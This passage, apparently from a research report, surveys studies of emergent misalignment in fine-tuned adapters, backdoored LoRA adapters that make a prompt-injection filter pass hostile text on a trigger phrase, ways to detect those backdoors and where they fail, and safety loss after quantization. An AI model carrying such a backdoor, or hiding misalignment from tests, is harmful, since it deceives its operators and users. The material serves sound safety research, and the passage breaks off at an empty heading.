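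|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

How much an adapter changes behaviour depends heavily on the base model. The two newest models changed least, but that may not mean they are more robust. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters modified the attention weights (which move information between tokens) in only 16 of the 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the adapters left untouched. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain the null result. An adapter that modified more of the model might have a larger effect.

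Gemma-4-31B's average result also makes it look safer than its individual results do. Its rise in deception was 0.425, meaning 42.5% of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. The models' rates on the deception test were already between 46% and 70% before training, and a model that started at 60% would have ended at 77% with that rise.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control adapter on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no rise in bad behaviour, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning itself. This result also counts against harmless data having a large effect, since the eight behaviours include complying with dangerous requests. The Dolly experiment did find a substantial rise, but it used different data and training settings, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

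Refusals in the table barely changed, even where bad behaviour rose a lot. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong signal when they tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. An operator who tests a new adapter only by checking that it refuses harmful requests could therefore approve one that gives dangerous answers to innocent questions. Incoherent replies might be the first visible symptom, but they are an unreliable one, since Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but had only a moderate rise in bad behaviour.

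A short test for emergent misalignment can miss changes in behaviour. Researchers usually ask a model the same eight open questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues ran that test on all 104 adapters, and the scores correlated well with the overall size of the change (0.84). But the adapters trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Adapters trained on one set of wrong mathematics also scored 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

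These figures have limits. Language models judged the replies, and one person checked a sample of the judgements. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so a different random seed could change the order of models with similar scores. They excluded incoherent replies from the behaviour scores. For Ministral-3-14B, which lost both coherence and capability, some of the apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

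### How robust is the effect?

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, but they doubt some of other researchers' conclusions about it. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. In their first results, about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment rate, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

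Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They also found no consistent link between bad behaviour and the sudden shifts in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had reported as a sign of the change.

Their criticism concerns the explanations and the cure more than the effect itself, which has now appeared across many models and datasets. The failed cure matters most to an operator, because training a misaligned adapter on a little good data may seem to fix it when the model has only picked up a superficial feature, such as answer length. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some attempted fixes hid the misalignment. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt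 contained certain cues from the training context.

### Hidden triggers

Someone can also plant such conditional behaviour on purpose. This is called a backdoor, and it appears only under conditions that person chose, such as when a message contains a particular phrase. Adapters are a convenient way to spread backdoors. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker doesn't need access to anyone's training process and can instead publish an adapter on a sharing site.

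*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested how well a user could detect a backdoor in an adapter. The adapters in the study turned a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made the filter pass such text as harmless whenever a trigger phrase came first. Without the phrase, the filters with a backdoor were about 95% accurate, much like the clean ones, so a user who checked only the accuracy would have had no reason to suspect anything.

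These are laboratory demonstrations. Lelle trained every adapter in the study, so the results don't show how many of the hundreds of thousands of adapters on public sites contain a backdoor. Published attacks also don't work on every model. Li, Liu and colleagues tested an attack that carries a backdoor from one language to another, and it failed completely on the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters they tried, although it had reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger ones.

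### Probing the behaviour

Lelle compared two ways to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In one, the tester runs the adapter with each of about 20 candidate phrases in front of inputs that the filter should block, and records how often the filter lets them through. The tester then calculates the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. If one of 20 phrases gets 60% of these inputs through and the rest get none through, the average is 3% and the gap is 57 percentage points. A clean adapter should have low values for both.

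Lelle calibrated this test on 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 with a backdoor, and measured how well it separated them by AUC. This is the probability that a random adapter with a backdoor scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the exact trigger removed from the list but similar phrases left in, both numbers had an AUC of 1.000, and each was enough to detect all 30 backdoors. The similar phrases still set off the backdoors because the model had learned to react to a distinctive token in the trigger rather than to the whole phrase.

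When Lelle removed every phrase that resembled the trigger, the AUC fell to about 0.92. The test then detected 25 of the 30 backdoors using the gap and 26 using the average, with no false alarms. It missed only weak backdoors, which didn't work reliably for the attacker.

A second trigger was much harder to find. It was longer and made mostly of common words, and the model learned to react to a combination of them. With no similar phrase in the list, the gap didn't separate the clean adapter, which scored 0.029, from the three with a backdoor, which scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. The average did a little better, catching two of the three and leaving the third exactly on the threshold. A tester who doesn't know what the trigger might look like therefore can't take a clean result as proof that an adapter is safe.

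The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lelle set each threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of those four could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and setting off a false alarm.

This method is also harder to use on a chat assistant. A filter gives one of two answers, so a tester can easily count the wrong ones. The insurer's assistant writes free text, so the tester would first have to decide what a planted response might look like. Lelle didn't test adapters for this kind of assistant.

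### Measuring the weights

The other method needs no prompts. For each matrix the adapter changes, Lelle calculated the size of the change by squaring the entries of BA, adding them up, taking the square root and adjusting for the matrix's dimensions. The detection statistic is the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter's 196 matrices. It measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes, and an ordinary processor can compute it in under a second.

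On the same 34 adapters, this statistic also had an AUC of 1.000, and it detected the weak backdoors that probing had missed. But the lowest value among the adapters with a backdoor was only about 1% above the highest value among the clean ones.

Lelle then repeated both tests on two other base models. The table gives the probing results with the original thresholds and with phrases similar to the trigger in the list.

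| Base model | Backdoors found by probing | False alarms from probing | AUC of the weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.556 |

Unlike the weight statistic, probing carried over to both models without adjustment, although the numbers are small. On the 7B model, Lelle measured 4 clean adapters and 19 with a backdoor, and the random starting point of training affected the weight statistic more than the backdoor did. None of the study's 19 weight statistics worked well on that model. The best one found 9 of the 19 backdoors at a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters.

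On Llama, four other weight statistics, including the average size of the changes, perfectly separated clean adapters from those with a backdoor, but the comparison involved only three of each. A defender would have to train a set of clean adapters for each base model to learn which statistic works, and might find that none does.

The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold calibrated at rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. This is easier to fix, because an adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank, and a tester can calibrate a separate threshold for each rank.

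An established method for detecting backdoors can fail on a new kind of model. Lelle tried STRIP, an older method that adds random harmless text to an input and measures how much the model's answer varies. It treats steady answers as suspicious because a trigger should force the same answer every time. In a trial on six adapters, answers varied more with the backdoored adapters than with the clean ones, so STRIP ranked them in exactly the wrong order.

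Merging an adapter into the base model makes inspection even harder because it leaves no separate file to measure. An engineer with the exact base weights could subtract them from the merged weights to approximate the adapter's update, BA, but rounding in the merged file could easily obscure a 1% difference. Probing still works on a merged model because it uses only the model's replies.

### Adapters in combination

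All of these tests examine one adapter at a time, and operators sometimes use more than one. Suppose the insurer merges an adapter for a friendlier tone into its base model in spring, then loads a claims adapter on top in October. An adapted layer now computes

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

The maker of the claims adapter trained it on W, without the tone adapter. The two changes add up inside one layer, but the model's later layers don't respond in proportion, so the combined behaviour can't be predicted by adding the results of two separate tests. Each adapter might weaken refusals too little to fail a safety test alone, but the pair might still fail it. The insurer would have to test the two together to find out. The server's model list wouldn't show the need for this test, because it would include the claims adapter but not the tone adapter already merged into the weights.

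## How much does quantization change a model's behaviour?

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits changes the wording of many replies, but in published tests it has had little effect on how often models refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits, the results vary by build. Many copies behaved much like their originals, some refused far fewer harmful requests, and a few refused more. Below 4 bits, damage is common. These results are for ordinary quantization, in which nobody is trying to make the model misbehave.

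### Quality scores and refusals

People who quantize a model usually check that the copy still works. One common check is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text. Another compares the copy's answers with reference answers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a copy that passes such checks still refuses the requests the original refused.

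The study covers 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters each, including one baseline per model. The quantized builds use AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF formats, from 8 bits down to 2. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which automatically scores how closely a reply matches a reference text in meaning. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds had quality scores no more than 2 points below the original's, but their refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

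| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusals, by judge model (points) | Quality held but refusals fell | Rejected after all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 | 5 |

Three of the seven results look odd. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points of BERTScore, and the GPTQ build of Phi-2 gained 3. Rounding doesn't give a model new abilities, so these gains suggest that the score reflected something other than quality, such as the style or length of the replies. Refusal rates also fell the most in these three builds, by 55 to 68 points. The builds may be broken, and a person who read a few of their replies might have noticed.

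The other four copies, AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, are harder to dismiss because they stayed within 1.5 points of their original quality while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points. Kadadekar also compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others, so no single rule for estimating safety from a quality score could have worked for all six models.

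The study's two main limits are that it provides no direct evidence about models larger than 7 billion parameters and that it used language models to judge the replies. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items, agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and didn't clear any of the builds the study had flagged. But two language models could make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels.

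Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures, and used six judge models to score about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that got a harmful reply) stayed the same or fell at 4 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

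Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues found even less change in *Silent Alarm* (2026). They sent 313 harmful requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits (NF4). At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies stayed the same or fell in all six, and no quantized version differed from its original by more than 3 percentage points. Kaya also describes an audit of 66 quantized variants in which no quantization method was consistently the safest.

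AWQ looks dangerous in one study and mostly harmless in another. To judge whether these differences are meaningful, we need to know how much a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Answers that change in both directions

Kaya measured this variation before testing any 4-bit build. The study used 562 harmful requests and three models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In this test, the model had to continue a compliant answer from its first eight tokens. This "forced start" leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a small change can switch them from one to the other.

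An 8-bit build of each model served as the control. Its rounding is so fine that it predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, so it shouldn't be more or less safe. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three 8-bit models' replies matched the original token for token. Rerunning the original weights produced identical text every time in the two models checked, so the rounding caused these differences.

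Churn, the share of prompts whose judged result changed in either direction, was 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0%. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

If b prompts change from safe to harmful and c change from harmful to safe, out of n prompts, then

shift in the rate = (b − c) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

For 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the published percentages correspond to about 29 prompts that changed in one direction and 25 in the other. The churn is 54/562, or 9.6%, and the shift is 4/562, or 0.7%. The likely cause is the near-ties between candidate tokens described in the first section.

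Random sampling changes a model's behaviour about as often as 4-bit rounding does. When Kaya let the models choose tokens partly at random, two runs of the same original weights differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build differed on only slightly more, 18.1% and 19.4%. If the insurer's assistant answers one borderline question differently in October, that alone is very weak evidence that somebody quantized it.

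Other studies also found large effects from sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B, without quantization, rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. In Prasad and Pal's tests, the flip rate reached 53% in the most vulnerable case, even though average attack success often changed little. They mostly found that quantization and high temperature together had an effect no larger than the sum of their separate effects. A lower temperature isn't always safer. In one example from *Q-resafe* (2025), Llama-2-7B refused a request at temperature 0.9 but complied at 0.7.

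### Two shifts in opposite directions

When quantization really changes how often a model complies, most of the changed answers shift in the same direction. Kaya found two such shifts in 4-bit builds made with round-to-nearest, of which one increased compliance and the other decreased it.

When quantized to 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into dropping its refusals. The model began its own replies in this test. An effect had appeared on 200 exploratory prompts, so the study tested it again on 400 new ones. The original complied with 45.0% of the new prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did, a gap of 41. If the two directions had been equally likely, the gap would typically have been about 8, the square root of the 67 prompts on which the builds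 differed. The 8-bit build differed from the original by 1.3 percentage points, which is well within chance.

The 4-bit build hadn't become better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, compared with 9.5% for the original, but its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The jailbreak-style comparison was exploratory and wasn't corrected for multiple tests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If it holds, the 4-bit copy would be more likely to refuse a customer's honest but oddly phrased question.

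Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way, but only with the forced start. According to the judge model, its harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written which. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. Much of the disagreement was over replies that hit the 128-token limit just as they were starting to comply. Kaya labelled these as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

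Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. On the 200 exploratory prompts, its 4-bit build complied with jailbreaks 10 percentage points more often than the original, which suggested a loss of safety. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and wasn't significant after correction.

General damage to the models doesn't explain the two shifts. Kaya measured this damage by how much less probability each build gave to the original's replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least probability of the three models but had the largest shift on jailbreaks. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 build lost more than any other working build, yet it continued harmful replies about as often as the original.

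### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Perhaps any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would make Llama-3.2-3B refuse more. Or perhaps the effect depends on exactly which weights went up and which went down. Kaya separated these possibilities by adding artificial errors to the original weights W. If E is the real rounding error (the rounded weights minus the original ones), the artificial versions were

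- the mirror, W − E, in which every error has the opposite sign
- three versions of W plus a shuffled copy of E
- three versions of W plus random noise of the same size as E.

The six shuffled and noisy versions shifted Llama-3.2-3B by an average of −1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B by an average of +0.4, both compatible with zero. In both models, the mirror's estimate had the opposite sign to the real error's, although neither was significant on its own.

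The scaling experiment then multiplied the real error, E, by a factor a and tested W + aE. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points.

| Factor a | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced start |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (mirror) | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| 0 (original) | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| 1 | −10.7 | +4.8 |
| 2 | −17.8 | +10.7 |

The row for a = 1 comes from 16-bit models that contain the 4-bit errors. The real 4-bit files gave nearly the same results, −10.3 and +6.2.

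These results are good evidence that the pattern of the error matters, not just its size. The mirror and the real error are equally large, but they moved both models in opposite directions, and the models moved steadily further as the real error grew. A perplexity check would probably have passed the half-size version of Llama-3.2-3B, because it predicted text almost as well as the original, but its jailbreak compliance rate was already 5.8 points lower.

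Random errors can also change a model's behaviour. The six artificial versions of Llama-3.2-3B showed changes from −7.3 to +6.5 points, which averaged near zero only because the positive and negative changes mostly cancelled out. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, nearly half the real effect, so shuffling may have preserved something that matters, such as the sizes of the errors in each block of weights. Six random versions are too few to show the full range. Most plausibly, many disturbances of this size shift a model's refusals somewhat, in a direction that is hard to predict, and each quantized file contains one such disturbance.

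This would explain why builds with the same number of bits behave differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0, not significant). llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed the judged result on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits per weight than the default 4-bit format, but another build of Qwen2.5-3B with just as many bits shifted by 4.1 points, so the extra bits alone don't explain the lack of a significant shift.

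### Why the audits disagree

Two of the audits tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and found opposite effects for GPTQ. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate fell by 22.7 percentage points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ build hardly changed, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5.2 percentage points less often than the original.

The files were almost certainly different. Kaya made the builds with mlx-lm, a toolkit for Apple computers, while Kadadekar describes the other set as backed by Hugging Face. Both methods use sample text to choose the rounded values, so changing the sample can change the error. If the specific rounding error determines which way a model's behaviour shifts, two "4-bit AWQ" copies of one model can easily shift in different directions.

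The prompts also differed. Kadadekar measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, while Kaya's comparison used jailbreaks. A model that refuses nearly every plain request has little room to refuse more, so its refusal rate can mostly only fall, while a model that complies with 45% of jailbreaks can change in either direction. This probably explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. When Kaya gave the 4-bit round-to-nearest build of Llama-3.2-3B harmful requests without a forced start, it complied with 4.4% of them, compared with 6.4% for the original. This result is far from a 20-point loss of refusals, although the study didn't test its AWQ and GPTQ builds on those prompts.

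Another possible explanation is that quantization mostly harms models whose safety was already weak. Prasad and Pal's result for SmolLM3-3B fits this. So does a study of sixteen models by Wu and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaya, which found that quantization shrinks the margins by which models make decisions. Refusals with small margins would then be lost first. But a model that refuses most requests can also lose many of its refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 percentage points in the GPTQ build, so the original must have refused at least 68% of the requests.

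Two audits could easily report different results for identical files because the measured change depends on the method used. Kadadekar's keyword search and judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one Mistral-7B build. The Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B counts as dangerous in that study because its refusal rate fell by 13.6 points on the direct measure. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, which would put it below the study's 10-point threshold. In Kaya's main test, the human labels gave a shift three times as large as the judge's.

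Researchers have also tried to predict which builds shift by measuring the models' internals, with little success. Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, and none separated the dangerous builds from the others well. The direction associated with refusals, for example, stayed almost the same in every build (a cosine similarity above 0.97), even in those that had stopped refusing. Kaya found that the rounding error pushed the models' internal state along that direction, as expected, but also in builds and settings where behaviour hadn't changed.

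Prosvirnin and colleagues measured which words a model was internally ready to use just before it replied. In three ordinary Qwen models quantized to 4 bits, words of compliance became relatively more prominent on dangerous prompts. They call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but the same three models didn't produce more harmful replies. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal is an early warning of weakness under a stronger attack or has no practical effect.

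The wording of a model's refusals was a more useful sign. In Kadadekar's data, builds that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways. An index of four such features flagged all ten builds whose refusals fell while quality held up, counting one that narrowly missed the quality standard, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low risk. However, Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using these same builds, so the index might do worse on new ones.

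### Stereotypes and fairness

Models also learn during training not to guess about people. BBQ, a widely used set of questions, tests this with short descriptions of people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is that it's impossible to tell. A model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 of these questions to three models at five precisions, five times each. They took the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization.

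| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity rise, 4-bit | Perplexity rise, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

At 3 bits, quantization causes a real loss, not only churn. Averaged over the three models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

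The 4-bit figures are harder to interpret because they count only new stereotyped answers, and quantization also removes some. On questions that the original model almost always answered with a stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Because answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, a few "new" biases would probably appear even if the original model answered the questions again. The 8-bit figures give a rough idea of how much of the effect is chance, and the 4-bit figures are well above the 8-bit ones in all three models.

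Perplexity was again a poor guide to how many new stereotypes a model developed. Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits but the most new stereotypes. At 3 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose nearly three times as much as Mistral-7B's, but Qwen2.5-7B developed a third as many new stereotypes. The paper's abstract gives the rise in perplexity at 4 bits as under 3%, but its table shows rises of 2.8% to 10.5%.

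*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized builds with their ten original models on 13 sets of questions about bias, 5.1 million responses in all. The overall bias score changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons, and it was about as likely to improve as to get worse. Even where the score didn't change significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased.

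On most of the question sets, quantization changed 10% to 20% of uncertain answers but fewer than 2% of confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause. The 4-bit builds changed 4 to 6 times as much as the 8-bit ones. Larger models did not consistently change less, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

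Quantization can make a model less fair to some social groups even if its average bias score stays the same. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. An insurer that tracked only one fairness score for its assistant might miss that quantization had made the assistant less fair to older customers and fairer to younger ones.

### Long replies, reasoning and tool calls

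Most of these tests use short answers, and there are some signs that quantization changes longer text more. Hua and colleagues found the largest changes, in both directions, on the four sets of questions that ask for free text. The 21% figure comes from one of these sets, in which the model holds a five-turn conversation and only the last reply counts. Some of the flips may be errors by Llama Guard, which classified the free-text replies and often wrongly flagged them on two of the four sets.

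In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Qwen model endorsed stereotypes in 4.2% of cases at about 5.2 bits per weight, 5.3% at 2.8 bits and 7.8% at 1.1 bits, while the safeguards measured with short answers stayed flat. This suggests that short-answer tests can miss changes that appear elsewhere, but the evidence is three measurements, two of them at well below the precision of a normal 4-bit build.

Kaya tripled the 128-token limit for 150 prompts to check whether the two shifts depended on it. Llama-3.2-3B's shift stayed at −10.7 points, and Qwen2.5-3B's went from +4.0 to +6.0. Even the new limit of 384 tokens is short for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

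Only 8% of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies matched the original all the way through, and most replies were about 128 tokens long. If the chance of diverging were the same at every token, it would be roughly 2% per token, and almost no 1,000-token reply would match. A long chain of reasoning will therefore almost always be worded differently after quantization.

A quantized model may still reach the same answer as the original. VESSL's INT4 rebuild of Kimi K3 roughly matched the original's benchmark scores. But those benchmarks measure quality, and there is much less evidence about how quantization affects a reasoning model's refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in every model that had one.

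The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to stop at the end of its reply and went on to write the user's next message. Kaya saw this in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts and in no other build tested. Expanding the rounded weights back to 16 bits left the fault in 8.5% of replies, so it comes from the weights and not from the software that runs them. A tool call is a structured request that a model writes for another program to carry out, and the program relies on the model to start and stop in the right places. A similar fault in a tool call could make the program act on an instruction that no user gave. This is an inference, since neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested tool calls.

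An operator can also quantize the key–value (KV) cache, where a model stores intermediate results for each earlier token so it doesn't have to compute them again. Storing the cache in fewer bits saves memory in long conversations and doesn't change the weight files, so their digests would stay the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Some model families tolerated much coarser rounding than others, and no single bit-width was safe for all of them.

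### Repairing a quantized model

Using more bits was the most reliable fix in these experiments. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after statistical correction, and Kadadekar's Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M builds changed by less than 3 points. But an 8-bit file takes nearly twice the memory of a 4-bit one, which may defeat the purpose of quantizing.

Using a few extra bits in a 4-bit build worked less well. For Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was 4.1 points with smaller blocks of weights and 8.0 with a mixed recipe that stores some weights at 6 bits, compared with 6.2 for the default. Changing the quantizer worked better. Q4_K_M removed the shift in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and AWQ removed it in Llama-3.2-3B. But these results can't be turned into a rule for choosing a quantizer, because AWQ left most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift and produced some of the worst builds in Kadadekar's audit.

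The mixed recipe may have protected the wrong weights. Rath and Maliakkal suggest finding the weights responsible for a model's caution and keeping only those at full precision. Prosvirnin and colleagues mention that restoring the original weights in just a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour, but they give no figures. Rath and Maliakkal also suggest simulating rounding during safety training, so that the model learns refusals that survive it.

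Other methods build safety into quantization. An ordinary quantizer is designed to keep the model's numerical outputs close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds an objective for preserving the model's safety training. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety training during quantization, which could help when an earlier fine-tune has weakened it. *Q-resafe* instead patches the model's safety after quantization.

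Kadadekar didn't evaluate any of these methods, and Kaya's builds didn't use them, so the two audits don't show how many lost refusals these methods would recover. A fair test would have to count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, because otherwise a repair that made the model refuse everything would look like a complete success.

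## Can a user tell from outside which copy is answering?

A user can sometimes tell, but needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with and has to send many prompts. The published tests detect 4-bit copies fairly well and 8-bit copies badly, and they rarely show what caused a difference.

Suppose the insurer rents its model from a provider that advertises the original 16-bit weights but could save money by running a 4-bit copy. The insurer's engineer can see the text of each reply and, with some providers, its token probabilities, but not the launch command, the model folder or the digests.

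### Asking the model, or running a benchmark

Asking a model what it is rarely reveals whether a quantized copy is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions 500 times each to several models and their FP8 copies. The replies named at most a model family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of attempts to get the parameter count or the quantization succeeded, and the models often refused or made up a value. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that makes one model claim to be another, which worked most of the time in their tests.

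A benchmark is better evidence, but one run is rarely enough to identify which copy is answering. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their FP8 copies on four common benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, every copy scored within half a point of its original. On school maths problems, Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% and its copy 87.5%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.0 points between runs. On hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% to 29.6%.

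The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B, whose score on competition maths fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. An engineer might notice a drop like that, but if the provider doesn't disclose the sampling temperature it uses, she can't tell whether a different model or a different setting caused it.

She could also turn off random sampling and check whether the service and her own copy write exactly the same text. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the providers' replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. Kaya got identical text by rerunning the original weights, but providers differ in their hardware and software.

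### Comparing two piles of replies

Replies vary even when they come from the same copy, so a user has to compare many of them. She collects one set from the service and another from a trusted copy with the same settings, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced this approach for language model services in *Model Equality Testing*.

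Their test measures the match between two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character. It then computes a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average match within the service's pile + average match within the trusted pile − 2 × average match between the piles

If replies from the same pile match in 12 positions on average and replies from different piles match in 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To find out whether 4 is large, the engineer shuffles all the replies into two new piles and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, she concludes that the two sources differ.

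The power of a test is the share of trials in which it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues could detect quantization with what they call nontrivial power. Cai and colleagues got weaker results with INT8 copies. For smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was often close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate. The test worked better on a larger model, but its power dropped to about 0.05 when only a fifth of the replies came from the INT8 copy.

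A user can also train a classifier to tell the copies' replies apart, but results conflict. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models, and their accuracy was about chance, between 48.7% and 51.7%. But Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, applied a simple classifier to replies that Gao and colleagues had published and separated 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3-70B from the 16-bit version almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00). The same method performed close to chance on Llama-3-8B. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

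### The rank-based uniformity test

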